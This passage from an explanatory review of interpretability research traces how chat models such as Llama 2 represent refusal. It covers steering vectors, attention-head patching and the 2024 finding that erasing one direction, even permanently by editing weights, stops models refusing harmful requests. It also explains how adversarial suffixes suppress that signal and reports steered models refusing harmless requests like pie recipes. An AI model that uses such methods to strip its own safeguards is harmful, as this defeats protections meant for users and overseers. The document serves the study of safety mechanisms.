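| 7B fine-tuned to comply, rating of free text | 4.36 | 4.34 | 4.34 |

On multiple-choice questions, subtracting the vector reduced refusal more than a direct instruction did. A system prompt telling the 13B model never to refuse lowered the probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.74, while subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56, and doing both lowered it to 0.41. The instruction worked better than the vector for increasing refusal. A prompt telling the model always to refuse raised the probability to 0.95, and adding the vector as well reduced it slightly to 0.92.

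The steering had little effect on general knowledge. Panickssery and colleagues tested the steered 13B model on questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, with each question cut to two answer options. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.64 after subtracting the refusal vector and 0.59 after adding it. Subtraction therefore didn't work by making the model worse at multiple-choice questions. However, the benchmark doesn't measure loss of coherence in longer text, which was the problem with the August method.

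Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, later repeated the multiple-choice test for refusal on the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. The effect was again strongest at a depth of about 40% of the layers, and it shrank as the models grew. They fitted a curve to the peak effect in each model:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x)

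With x as the model's size in billions of parameters, the curve gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 for the largest model, so nearly all the decline comes between 7B and 13B. The curve has three constants and only three models to fit, so it could match almost any three values that fall and then level off, and it is weak evidence about models of other sizes.

Ali and colleagues also found that, in all three models, subtracting the refusal vector had more effect than adding it. They suggest that RLHF had already pushed the models towards refusal, which left more room to move them away from it. The figures from the 2023 paper fit this explanation. The 7B model's probability of refusing started at 0.74. Adding the vector raised it by 0.15 out of a possible 0.26, and subtracting the vector lowered it by 0.32 out of a possible 0.74, so adding had a somewhat larger effect relative to the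 room available.

#### Free text

Steering barely changed the ratings of free-text replies. Panickssery and colleagues removed the answer options from the held-out refusal questions, let the 7B model reply in its own words, and had GPT-4 rate 50 replies from 0 (fully forthcoming) to 10 (a refusal). The average was 4.62 without steering, 4.62 with the vector added and 4.60 with it subtracted, a difference equivalent to one point on one of the 50 replies.

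The paper's introduction claims that adding the vectors raised GPT-4's ratings of all seven behaviours and subtracting them lowered the ratings. In the 7B results, this held for five of the seven. For example, the average rating for preferring immediate rewards rose from 1.65 to 4.38 with addition and fell to 0.20 with subtraction, and the rating for corrigibility rose from 2.82 to 4.70 and fell to 2.30. Refusal didn't respond to either change, and coordination with other AIs rose from 0.26 to 0.58 with subtraction instead of falling.

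The claim could still hold under other conditions. Panickssery and colleagues also chart free-text ratings for the 13B model, and the sample replies in the paper use multipliers of 2 and −2, twice the strength in the table. In the refusal sample, someone asks the 7B model for its favourite planet. It answers that an AI has no personal preferences when the vector is added, but calls itself a space enthusiast and chooses Earth when the vector is subtracted. This is the same kind of change as in the August post, where the model stopped disclaiming opinions, and it isn't evidence about harmful requests.

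*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* summarises the paper as showing that steering changes multiple-choice answers but doesn't effectively bypass refusal in open-ended text. The ratings for the 7B model at ordinary strength support this reading. However, the researchers limited the multipliers to protect the quality of the text, so the ratings don't rule out that stronger steering would work.

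For comparison, Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of the 7B model on the refusal questions, training one to choose the refusing letter and the other to choose the complying letter. On the multiple-choice test, the probability of refusing went to 1.00 in the first copy and 0.00 in the second. In free text, their average refusal ratings went only to 5.34 and 4.34. GPT-4 rated the second copy's replies almost as highly for refusal as the model's replies before fine-tuning.

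So the multiple-choice format may be more of a problem than the vector. A model can choose the letter next to a complying answer without writing such an answer, so training or steering that choice may have little effect on whether it writes refusals. The rating scale could also be insensitive, though fine-tuning for survival instinct moved the average from 4.75 to 8.86 in one direction and to 0.00 in the other. Neither explanation fits the result that adding the refusal vector to the copy trained to refuse lowered its rating from 5.34 to 4.42, which Panickssery and colleagues call counter-intuitive.

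Steering could also have made some replies more forthcoming and others less so without changing the average rating. An average near the middle of the scale might mean that about half the replies were outright refusals, or that most replies hedged. A count of refusals, such as Zou and colleagues used, would have been easier to interpret.

#### Transfer between layers and from the base model

Panickssery and colleagues also tested whether the vectors were specific to one layer or one stage of training. Vectors from layer 13 still worked when added at other layers, and they worked better at some earlier layers than at layer 13. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The researchers suggest that the model may already have used the relevant information by then, so changing it no longer has the same effect.

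They also computed vectors from the base version of Llama 2 7B and added them to the chat model. The effects transferred significantly, especially between layers 10 and 15. The similarity between the base and chat vectors generally fell at later layers, except for a peak between layers 7 and 15. Panickssery had already compared the two models' vectors in a forum post published in October 2023.

For refusal, this suggests that the base model already distinguished declining from complying, presumably because its training data included plenty of text in which people decline requests. The transfer adds to the probe results on base models by showing that a vector from the base model changes the chat model's behaviour. But it is weak evidence about how refusals start, because the same method did not change the chat model's free-text refusal ratings even when it used the chat model's own vector.

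### How the designs differ

| | August 2023 post | Zou and colleagues | Panickssery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models steered for refusal | Llama 2 7B Chat | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat |
| Contrast | Declining and complying answers | Harmful and harmless instructions | Refusing and complying answers |
| Where they intervened | One layer | Multiple layers, according to Zou | One layer, every token after the prompt |
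| Measure of success | Sample replies | Rates of refusal and compliance in free text | Probability of given answers, and GPT-4's ratings of free text |

Zou and colleagues' vector came from plain instructions, so it could have increased refusal by strengthening either the harmfulness signal or the refusal signal. The Llama vectors came from contrasting two answers to the same instruction, which removes most of the harmfulness signal, so they are more likely to represent refusal itself.

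But those vectors come from a point where the text already includes the chosen answer. They may represent that the current text is a refusal without being what makes a model start refusing. That would fit the positive readings at phrases such as "I apologize", as well as the strong effect on answer letters and the weak effect on free text.

Where the vector is added could matter too. CAA leaves the activations of the user's request unchanged, so the model still processes a harmful request as usual, and attention heads can carry that information to later tokens at every layer. A vector added at one layer has to outweigh this information. A longer vector might do so, but the output becomes less coherent as the vector grows. Zou and colleagues had an easier task in this respect because they were trying to increase refusal, which the harmful content of the request already made more likely. Their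 success is therefore compatible with the failure of subtraction on free text, even without accounting for the differences in models and vectors.

Only Zou and colleagues reported how often a model refused in responses it wrote freely. They reported using the harmfulness vector only in attempts to increase refusals, and the one large drop in refusals they reported came from a happiness vector. Neither group reported completely removing a refusal or harmfulness direction and counting the remaining refusals.

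## Tracing refusal to attention heads in Llama 2

Finding a vector that changes a model's refusals doesn't identify the parts of the network that normally produce them. Arditi and Obeso looked for those parts in Llama 2 7B Chat as part of Berkeley's Supervised Program for Alignment Research, with Panickssery as their mentor. They published *Refusal mechanisms* on LessWrong on 8 December 2023 and described the results as preliminary. They also extracted a single "refusal direction", which makes the post a close forerunner of the 2024 single-direction paper, which has the same two lead authors.

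### What an attention head does

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give a formula for how an attention head moves information between tokens. The head's output at token i is

hᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation at token j. The weights Aᵢⱼ set how much the head takes from each token, while the matrices W_V and W_O set what it reads there and how it writes the result. In chat models like Llama 2, a head can take information only from the current token and earlier ones.

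The heads in a layer work independently, so a researcher can replace the output of one head without changing the others. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total. Each layer also has an MLP, a block that processes every token separately and can't move information between tokens. So if a user asks about a bomb, some head has to carry information from the word "bomb" to the later token where the reply starts.

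### From 32 prompts to six heads

Arditi and Obeso used 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions, all of the form "Tell me how to make a {object}". The harmful objects included a bomb and a virus, and the harmless ones included a pie and a teddy bear. Only the object varied, so the two sets were much better matched than the AdvBench and ShareGPT prompts that Zou and colleagues used. The sets were also much narrower, because every harmful instruction was a request to make something dangerous.

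They measured refusal at the last token of the prompt:

refusal score = logit("Sorry") − logit("Sure")

A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a score of 3 means that "Sorry" is about 20 times as likely as "Sure". The score cleanly separated the harmful instructions from the harmless ones, but it is an indirect measure, because none of the sample refusals in the post begins with "Sorry" and most begin with "I cannot".

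They then copied activations from runs on harmful prompts into runs on harmless ones, one location at a time, and measured how much of the refusal score this restored. Three locations had a strong effect. Two were unsurprising, because patching the object's token in the early layers effectively changes "pie" to "bomb" in the prompt, and patching the last token in the late layers copies a nearly finished prediction.

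The third was in layers 5 to 15, at the opening bracket of the marker that ends the user's instruction, a token with no obvious connection to refusal. When Arditi and Obeso patched this token at layer 9, the model refused to explain how to make a pie and grouped pies with "any other harmful or illegal item". If the patch had carried over the object, the model should have refused to help with a bomb instead. The bracket seems to have carried a signal about harm or refusal separate from the object.

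Most of the effect at the bracket came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. Arditi and Obeso patched those heads one at a time and kept the six that scored above 0.005. In their residual stream patching, a score of 1 meant full recovery of refusal. If the head scores use the same scale, the cutoff was 0.5% of full recovery.

Patching all six heads together at the bracket produced a partial refusal. The model offered to help with the pie but declined to give a recipe containing harmful or illegal ingredients, then started listing ingredients. Doubling the heads' contributions produced an explicit refusal at the start, followed by some general tips about pies. With the doubled patch, the model also refused to help with a quilt, a poem, a website and a teddy bear, which it described as a living being.

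In a 2024 forum comment, Arditi cited this experiment as evidence of how easily his group could induce refusal by patching six heads at one token. The claim holds for the version that doubled the heads' outputs. Because doubling makes those outputs stronger than they are on a harmful prompt, the six heads at normal strength probably supply only part of the signal that makes the model refuse.

Arditi and Obeso also found similar results in preliminary tests with other prompt templates, and four refusal heads were common to all of them. This makes it less likely that the findings were specific to the chosen token and the arrangement of brackets and spaces in one template.

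### From six heads to one direction

All the heads write to the same residual stream, so their outputs are directly comparable. For each of the six heads, Arditi and Obeso subtracted the average output on harmless prompts from the average output on harmful ones. The six resulting vectors were similar, although the post doesn't say how similar, and they averaged them into one:

r = (1/6) Σₕ [mean_harmful(oₕ) − mean_harmless(oₕ)]

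Here oₕ is the output of head h at the bracket. This is again the difference in means, but calculated from the outputs of selected heads rather than the whole residual stream.

They added the vector to the residual stream at the bracket, in layers 5 to 10, while the model processed a request for a smoothie recipe. The model refused, and its reply still referred to smoothies. They then subtracted the vector at the same position and layers during a request for help with a biological weapon, and the model began to comply. The post gives one example of each effect and reports no refusal rate or comparison with a random vector, so it shows that the interventions can work but not how often.

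Arditi and Obeso suppressed refusal in one example, although contrastive activation addition had barely changed the same model's free-text refusals. They changed the activations at a token inside the prompt, at the depth where the refusal signal seemed to arrive, whereas contrastive activation addition changed those at the tokens after the prompt. The location may explain the difference in results, but one reply is too little evidence to tell. Arditi later said that his group couldn't consistently suppress refusal by subtraction, which also suggests that the example was a favourable one.

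The December post already contained much of what the April 2024 post reported. It contrasted harmful with harmless instructions, took a difference in means, called the result a refusal direction, and used it to increase or decrease refusal. However, it tested this on only one model and 32 very similar prompts, and it did not try directional ablation, which the 2024 work applied across many models.

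To explain refusal, Arditi and Obeso also proposed that early layers form a representation of the task, early-to-middle layers compute from it whether the task is harmful, and later layers use both to write the reply. On this account, the patches made the model treat a task about a pie as harmful without changing its representation of the task.

The replies fit this account, but they would also fit a patch that triggered refusal directly. Llama 2's stock refusal includes language about harm and ethical guidelines, so a model pushed into refusing a pie recipe may call the pie harmful only because it is repeating that language. Arditi and Obeso also suggest that the model represents the task and its harmfulness "separately, or orthogonally". The experiments support "separately", since one changed without the other, but Arditi and Obeso didn't measure whether the two representations are orthogonal.

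### Removing the heads

In the comments, a reader asked whether suppressing the six heads would make the model answer requests it normally refuses. Arditi replied that his team had tried replacing the heads' outputs on a harmful prompt with their outputs on a harmless one, and had also tried ablating the heads. The model still refused strongly in both cases. He concluded that other pathways also trigger refusal, so the six heads were sufficient to induce it but not necessary.

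*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how this can happen by comparing components to logic gates. In an AND gate, the output needs both inputs, so breaking either one stops the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. In an OR gate, either input is enough, so restoring one brings the behaviour back, and breaking only one has no effect. The six heads behaved like one input to an OR gate.

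They also describe backup heads, which become active when another head stops working. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Backup on that scale could hide the importance of the six heads. Arditi reported that the model still refused but gave no refusal scores, so removing the six heads may have weakened refusal, but not enough to change the reply.

Subtracting a vector derived from these heads suppressed refusal, but removing the heads themselves did not. A simple example shows how both results could be true. Suppose the model refuses whenever the total signal along the refusal direction is above 1. On a harmful prompt, the six heads contribute 2 and other components also contribute 2, while on a harmless prompt all components contribute 0.

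| Intervention | Total signal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt, six heads patched in | 2 | Refuses |
| Harmful prompt, six heads disabled | 2 | Refuses |
| Harmful prompt, 4 subtracted along the direction | 0 | Complies |

Disabling the heads removes only their own contribution, while subtracting a long enough vector along the direction can cancel the contributions of every component that writes to it. If many components write to one direction, intervening on that direction is better than intervening on any small group of components. Arditi and Obeso didn't test this explanation in December.

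A later replication on Google's Gemma 2 models suggests that the six-head result depends on the model. The blog post, *a replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'*, reports 11 heads above the same threshold of 0.005. Steering with the heads' contributions failed on the 2-billion-parameter model and worked on the 9-billion-parameter model only when the contributions were scaled up more than 26 times. A difference vector induced refusal in both models, but neither it nor the heads' contributions suppressed refusal.

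Later studies also differ on how much individual heads matter. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that particular heads can have a large effect on a model's safety, while *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) finds no single head necessary for refusal in a small Qwen model. The studies used different models and chose heads differently, so both findings could be right.

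### Forbidden Facts

That December, another group analysed a related behaviour in the same model. In *Forbidden Facts*, they told Llama 2 7B Chat to complete a factual statement truthfully but forbade it to say the correct answer. For example, the model had to name the state that contains the Golden Gate Bridge without saying "California". Refusing a harmful request involves a similar conflict, between helpfulness and harmlessness, but here the model had to suppress one word rather than decline a whole task.

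Forbidding the correct answer reduced the model's odds of giving it by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding an incorrect one. To find the cause, the researchers divided the model into 1,057 components that write to the residual stream at the last token: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. They ranked the components by how strongly each one suppressed the correct answer, then removed them cumulatively. They reported in their workshop abstract that 41 components were enough to account for the full suppression, but in a revised version they put the number at 35 (28 heads and 7 MLPs). They counted 34 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

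These counts aren't directly comparable with Arditi and Obeso's six heads. Those six were enough to start a refusal from a single token in the middle of the prompt, but only weakly unless their outputs were doubled. The 35 components accounted for an entire suppression effect at the end of the prompt, where components directly influence the next word. Explaining refusal as completely would probably take many more than six components, as the failed removal experiments also suggest.

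The 35 components were hard to interpret too, because they did different things and many relied on faulty rules of thumb. Some heads suppressed whatever word they attended to, whether or not it was forbidden. The researchers exploited this by mentioning California in the system prompt while forbidding an unrelated word, which made the model give a wrong answer about the bridge. They suggested that some behaviours may be computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no simpler way to predict them than running the model.

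Arditi disagreed in a comment on the researchers' forum post. He pointed out that they had discovered the trick by studying what the heads attended to, so their analysis had predicted the model's behaviour. One of the researchers replied that this was fair if understanding meant predicting some of the behaviour. But the trick worked on some prompts and failed on others, and he doubted that a rule covering every case would fit into 100 pages.

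### From circuits to features

In December, Arditi and Obeso planned to look for a more detailed refusal circuit, meaning the set of model components and connections that together produce refusal. According to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they applied activation patching, path patching (which limits a patch's effect to one later component) and attribution patching (a faster approximation). They found the rough outline of a circuit but gained little insight into refusal, so by April 2024 they had begun to study features, the concepts a model represents in its activations, rather than the components that write them.

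A footnote in the April post gives a possible reason for the difficulty. Research at the time suggested that fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly and tends to adjust existing circuits, or push activations towards particular regions, instead of building new circuits. Chat models learn to refuse during fine-tuning, so there may have been no dedicated refusal circuit to find. This explanation is plausible, but it was offered in retrospect and not tested.

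The December results gave a more direct reason to change approach. Removing six heads had left other routes to refusal intact, but the heads' outputs pointed in similar directions. If the other routes also passed through that direction, the researchers could test whether refusal depended on it without first identifying every component involved. They could look for the components afterwards. In their June 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues started from the direction and identified the eight heads that contributed most to it.

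## The 2024 single-direction experiments and what they added

In April 2024, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* reported that erasing one direction stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Disabling six attention heads had not stopped the refusals. The April experiments covered ten open models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The full paper, which Arditi and colleagues released in June and presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference later that year, added three Llama 2 models, bringing the total to 13.

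"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" claims that one direction in each model is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Each model has its own activation space, so the researchers had to find a separate direction for each.

They hypothesized that many different harmful instructions produce the same intermediate feature, and that once this feature is in the residual stream, the model writes in a sort of "should refuse" mode. They compared the feature to what Anthropic researchers have called high-level action features, which trigger a behaviour that lasts for many tokens.

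### How they found and tested the direction

The harmful instructions came from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC 2023, a set from a competition held that year. The harmless ones came from Alpaca. For each model, the researchers took the difference in means between the two sets. The April experiments used 512 instructions of each kind, and the June paper used 128.

The April post also reports good results with 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a direction computed from 32 instructions of each type has about four times the random error of one computed from 512. If the noisier direction still works, the gap between harmful and harmless activations must be large compared with the variation among individual prompts.

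This calculation gives one candidate direction per layer. The researchers erased each candidate and chose among them by how well this stopped refusals on a separate validation set. They therefore chose the direction for its effect on the model's behaviour, whereas researchers usually choose a probe for how well it classifies prompts.

AdvBench and Alpaca differ in style as well as harmfulness. Arditi agreed in a forum comment that AdvBench isn't the greatest dataset and that cleaner training data might help. But the problem is less serious here than it was for the probes. A direction that encoded only whether an instruction ended in a full stop could separate the two datasets almost perfectly, yet erasing it would be unlikely to make a model answer requests it normally refuses.

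To test whether the direction was necessary for refusal, the researchers erased it at every layer and token while each model responded to 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories such as fraud, disinformation and privacy. To test whether it was sufficient, they added it at one layer while the model responded to harmless Alpaca instructions, using 128 in April and 100 in June. They compared each model's replies with its replies to the same instructions without intervention.

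They scored the replies in two ways:

- The refusal score is 1 if the reply contains a stock phrase of refusal, such as "I'm sorry", and 0 if it doesn't.
- The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labels the reply safe, and 0 if it labels the reply unsafe.

Either score can mislead on its own. Arditi gave the example of a damaged model that only repeats "turtle", which would score 0 for refusal but 1 for safety. A reply that apologises and then answers anyway would count as a refusal even though its content was unsafe. The clearest evidence that erasure worked is a reply that scores 0 on both.

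### Results in both directions

Erasing the direction stopped the models from refusing most of the harmful instructions, and Llama Guard often labelled their replies unsafe. The replies were free text, where contrastive activation addition had shown almost no effect at ordinary strength. The test instructions came from a different collection than those used to find the direction. Arditi and colleagues report that the erasure can be made permanent by editing a model's weights, with minimal effect on its other capabilities.

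Adding the direction made the models refuse ordinary requests. Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning because the subject "can be used for malicious purposes". When asked why gamification matters in education, it replied that gamification is harmful and addictive. Llama 2 had made up similar objections to pies and teddy bears in December 2023.

In April, the researchers had selected the direction only for its ability to stop refusals. They then used the same direction to induce refusals. The second result is a more independent check on the first, because a direction that stopped refusals merely by disrupting the model would probably not cause coherent refusals when added.

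The increase in refusals was much larger than the eight percentage points Zou and colleagues had found on harmless instructions in Vicuna, and one reader asked why. Arditi replied that his group's intervention was fairly strong because it changed every token, including those the model had just generated. He expected changing fewer tokens to produce similar results. The two groups also used different models and vectors of different lengths, so the comparison doesn't show that the 2024 direction was better.

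As with the earlier steering studies, a comparison with random directions would help to interpret the results. In the same discussion, Arditi cited another researcher's finding that changing activations along certain directions strongly affects a model's behaviour, while most randomly sampled directions have little effect. The results are also hard to attribute to general damage, because the models still wrote fluent text after both interventions, and adding the direction had the opposite effect on refusal from erasing it.

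#### What happens under a jailbreak

The direction also let the researchers study adversarial suffixes, the automatically generated strings that had made Vicuna comply even though its harmfulness signal remained readable.

Arditi described a possible explanation in a comment on the April post. A suffix comes after the harmful instruction, and tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the suffix doesn't change activations at the instruction's own tokens. The refusal direction is strongly present there. At the tokens that mark the end of the user's turn, just before the reply begins, the suffix makes the direction much weaker. A random suffix of the same length weakens it far less.

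The adversarial suffix therefore seems to prevent the signal from reaching the point where the model starts its reply. This suggests that a jailbreak can reduce refusal while leaving harmfulness readable in one part of the prompt, so the choice of token matters in any probe experiment. However, Arditi had examined only adversarial suffixes at that stage, and other jailbreaks may work differently.

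### Why erasing worked better than subtracting

The toy example from the first section suggests why Arditi's group stopped refusals more consistently by erasing the direction than by subtracting it. Subtracting 4 along the direction moves the harmful activation (3,2) past zero to (3,−2), but leaves the harmful activation (5,6) partly harmful at (5,2). Erasing the direction returns both to their harmless values, (3,0) and (5,0).

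Changing the length of the subtracted vector can't solve this problem. Subtracting 2 leaves the activations at (3,0) and (5,4), while subtracting 6 leaves them at (3,−4) and (5,0). A vector long enough to stop refusal on the most strongly marked prompts will push the others well below zero. It will also shift any token that carried little of the direction, which probably includes many tokens in an ordinary reply. These shifts could explain the loss of coherence.

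Erasing a direction is also easier to repeat at different layers, because each further erasure removes only what components have written to the direction since the last one. Repeated subtraction accumulates, so subtracting 4 at each of ten layers would remove a total of 40, even if the original projection was only 6 and no later component added to it.

Erasing the direction at every layer may be unnecessary. Arditi commented that his group had found a narrow range of layers where the erasure mattered, but that they erased the direction at all layers because this method was clean and simple. Their results therefore don't show that refusal depends on the direction throughout the network.

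#### The role of the harmless baseline

Erasing the refusal direction sets a prompt's projection onto it to zero, which works well only if harmless prompts normally project to approximately zero. Arditi wrote that most do, while harmful prompts have strongly positive projections. He gave this as one reason erasing works much better than subtracting, and said it had motivated the group to try erasing.

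The same fact explains a detail of the April experiment on inducing refusal. The researchers replaced each harmless activation's component along the direction with the average component on harmful prompts. When a reader asked whether simply adding a vector would have been less effective, Arditi answered that it was about the same. In the toy example, both methods turn (3,0) into (3,4), because (3,0) has no component along the direction to remove.

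In some other models, activations on harmless prompts aren't near zero along the refusal direction. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) that researchers had assumed without justification that zero means a concept is absent. Typical activations are often far from zero, and a model may express some amount of a behaviour even on ordinary prompts.

Suppose the second coordinate of every activation in the toy example were 3 higher. Both averages would rise equally, so the difference in means would still be (0,4). But erasing that direction would now move the harmless activations to values that no prompt had produced. Marshall and colleagues correct for this by adding the average harmless component back after erasing.

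| Activation | Set | After erasing | After restoring the harmless average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | harmless | (3,0) | (3,3) |
| (5,3) | harmless | (5,0) | (5,3) |
| (3,5) | harmful | (3,0) | (3,3) |
| (5,9) | harmful | (5,0) | (5,3) |

Marshall and colleagues tested this correction on ten models. It made the most obvious difference in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Erasing the direction without restoring the harmless average made this model produce nonsense, but with the average restored, it wrote coherent text and stopped refusing. They inspected the activations and found that erasure was too strong an intervention in this model but not in Llama 2. This agrees with Arditi's explanation, since erasure worked only where the baseline was near zero.

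They also studied how well each method controls refusal. With plain addition, the outcome depends on how much of the direction the prompt already produces, so the same vector may push one prompt into refusal and leave another unaffected. Their method sets harmful and harmless prompts to the same level, which brought the two refusal rates much closer together in Llama 3 8B. Some difference remained, which they think could mean the vectors were flawed or the erasure was incomplete. *COSMIC* (2025) also treats the missing baseline as a limitation of the 2024 method, because erasure removes even what a harmless prompt normally expresses along the direction.

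The case for erasing the refusal direction rather than subtracting it is good for the models that Arditi and colleagues tested, but it depends on where those models' activations on harmless prompts lie. A failed erasure in a new kind of model would therefore not prove that refusal has no linear representation there.

### Where the result is weaker

Scores on general benchmarks barely changed after the erasure, which is much better evidence of preserved ability than the sample replies in the earlier posts. The exception was TruthfulQA, where scores fell. It tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, including some conspiracy theories and stereotypes. Chat models often decline to endorse such claims, so the direction may contribute to cautious answers as well as outright refusals. If so, the scores fell partly because refusal was removed, not because the model was generally damaged,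 but they still mean that the erasure changed more than responses to dangerous requests.

The edited Llama 2 models complied with many more harmful requests without Meta's default system prompt than with it. That prompt explicitly tells the model to avoid harmful content, so a model may be able to decline by following the instruction even when it can't use the refusal direction. As with the six attention heads, there would then be two ways to produce the same behaviour. The result also limits the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal, because a direction needed under one prompt may not be needed under another.

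*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the experiment and found a smaller effect. Erasing a refusal direction reduced the rate of refusing harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The researchers chose the layer where the direction best separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones, whereas the April team chose their direction by how well removing it worked. A direction that separates prompts well isn't necessarily the one that most affects the reply, so the selection method might explain some of the remaining refusals, and the model and prompts could explain the rest.

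*Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* extended the finding beyond English by examining refusal in 14 languages, using translations of harmful and harmless English prompts. It reports that the refusal direction is surprisingly similar across these languages. The original experiments could not rule out that the direction reflected particular English words, and this result makes that less likely.

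*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* leaves open what the direction represents. It suggests that the direction could stand for harm or danger, or for something with no simple interpretation.

How the refusal direction arises in training is also uncertain. Arditi wrote in a comment that preliminary evidence suggests base models learn a harmfulness feature that safety training then connects to refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found only a weak precursor in OLMo-3, an open model. The cosine similarity between the direction in the base model and the refusal direction in the trained one was 0.155, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would usually have a similarity even closer to 0, so the base model may contain some of the direction, but safety training seems to have changed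 it a great deal. The result comes from one model family, and others may differ.

### What was already known and what was new

The table compares the 2024 experiments with the main earlier studies of refusal and harmfulness. The last column lists any checks for side effects of the intervention.

| Study | Contrast | Intervention | Models | Refusal induced | Refusal removed | Other abilities measured |
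|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery, August 2023 | Declining and complying answers | Subtraction at one layer | 1 | Not reported | In sample replies, mostly about opinions | No |
| Zou and colleagues, October 2023 | Harmful and harmless instructions | Simple and conditional addition | 1 for harmfulness steering | Yes, mainly on jailbroken harmful instructions | One notebook example; a happiness vector removed it in another model | Compliance with harmless instructions |
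| *Refusal mechanisms*, December 2023 | Harmful and harmless instructions | Patching heads; adding and subtracting a vector | 1 | In examples | In one example | No |
| Panickssery and colleagues, December 2023 | Refusing and complying answers | Addition and subtraction at one layer | 2 | In multiple-choice answers | In multiple-choice answers, with almost no change in free text | MMLU |
| Zheng and colleagues, January 2024 | Harmful and harmless queries; refused and answered queries | Optimising a safety prompt | 8 | Yes, on harmful queries | Not the aim | General answer quality |
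| Arditi and colleagues, 2024 | Harmful and harmless instructions | Erasure at all layers; addition at one layer | 13 | Yes, in free text on harmless instructions | Yes, in free text, though less in Llama 2 with its system prompt | General benchmarks and TruthfulQA |

Several parts of the 2024 method had precedents. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* describes the difference in means as a common way to extract a concept. Zou and colleagues had already compared harmful with harmless instructions, as had Arditi and Obeso. Belrose and colleagues had erased other concepts at every layer of a model, and Wang and Shu had used steering to attack a safety-trained model in a November 2023 paper.

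Inducing refusal wasn't new either. The April post describes this result as unsurprising and implied by prior work, and Arditi repeated in the comments that using established steering methods to induce refusal is not novel. The 2024 experiments showed a larger effect in more models, but this mostly strengthened a conclusion researchers already had good reason to accept.

The main advance of the 2024 experiments was to remove refusal consistently while the model continued to write coherent text. Earlier researchers had reduced refusal in selected replies, in multiple-choice answers, or with a vector for a different concept. None had erased a refusal direction and counted how often the model still refused, so they had not tested whether the model needed such a direction to refuse.

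The 2024 experiments also covered a wider range of models, with five families and a fortyfold range of sizes. Earlier studies that steered a refusal or harmfulness vector had each used one or two models, all of them versions of Llama 2 Chat or Vicuna, so their results could have reflected one company's training data or one style of safety training. Zheng and colleagues had studied eight models, but they optimised safety prompts and didn't edit activations directly. The models in the 2024 experiments were still all open transformers from a short period, and according to the April post, the finding may not hold for larger future models or for those trained differently.

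Erasure at all layers was an existing mathematical operation, but its application to refusal was new. It changed the question from how far to push a model to whether the model can refuse without the direction. Erasure doesn't require choosing a vector length, as subtraction does, so its failures are easier to interpret, at least when harmless prompts project to about zero on the direction.

The more general idea that models represent concepts as directions was also well established. One of the supervisors of *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* later said that many people wrongly credit the paper with introducing steering vectors. The supervisor had considered it standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to a single direction, and hadn't expected the paper to be a big deal.

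Two other projects from the same months also changed refusal by steering activations. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, published three days after the April post, describes a method that finds steering vectors without labelled examples. Some of these vectors override safety training. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that steering refusal directly had only a weak effect on Llama 2 13B, and that changing the model's representation of its user had a larger effect.

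## Whether the direction stands for harm or refusal, and whether there is only one

The 2024 experiments showed that many chat models need a particular direction to refuse, but they didn't establish whether it represents harm or the decision to refuse. Harm and refusal mostly occur together on the plain prompts researchers used to find the direction.

The early studies described their directions differently. Zou and colleagues called their Vicuna vectors harmfulness directions. In December 2023, Arditi and Obeso called theirs a refusal direction but described a harmfulness signal that triggers refusal. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they and their co-authors kept the name for convenience and made no claim about what the direction means. Testing whether a direction represents harm or refusal requires prompts where the two don't coincide, such as harmful instructions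 that a model follows and harmless ones that it refuses.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such prompts on Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. Each model's chat format adds a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction to mark its end. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last of these added tokens, just before the reply.

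Removing the added tokens lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench instructions from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 59% in Llama 3. Part of the decision to refuse therefore seems to form after the instruction ends.

At each position and layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of refused harmful instructions and those of accepted harmless ones. They then scored each mismatched prompt by which average it resembled more:

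s(x) = cos(x, mean of refused harmful) − cos(x, mean of accepted harmless)

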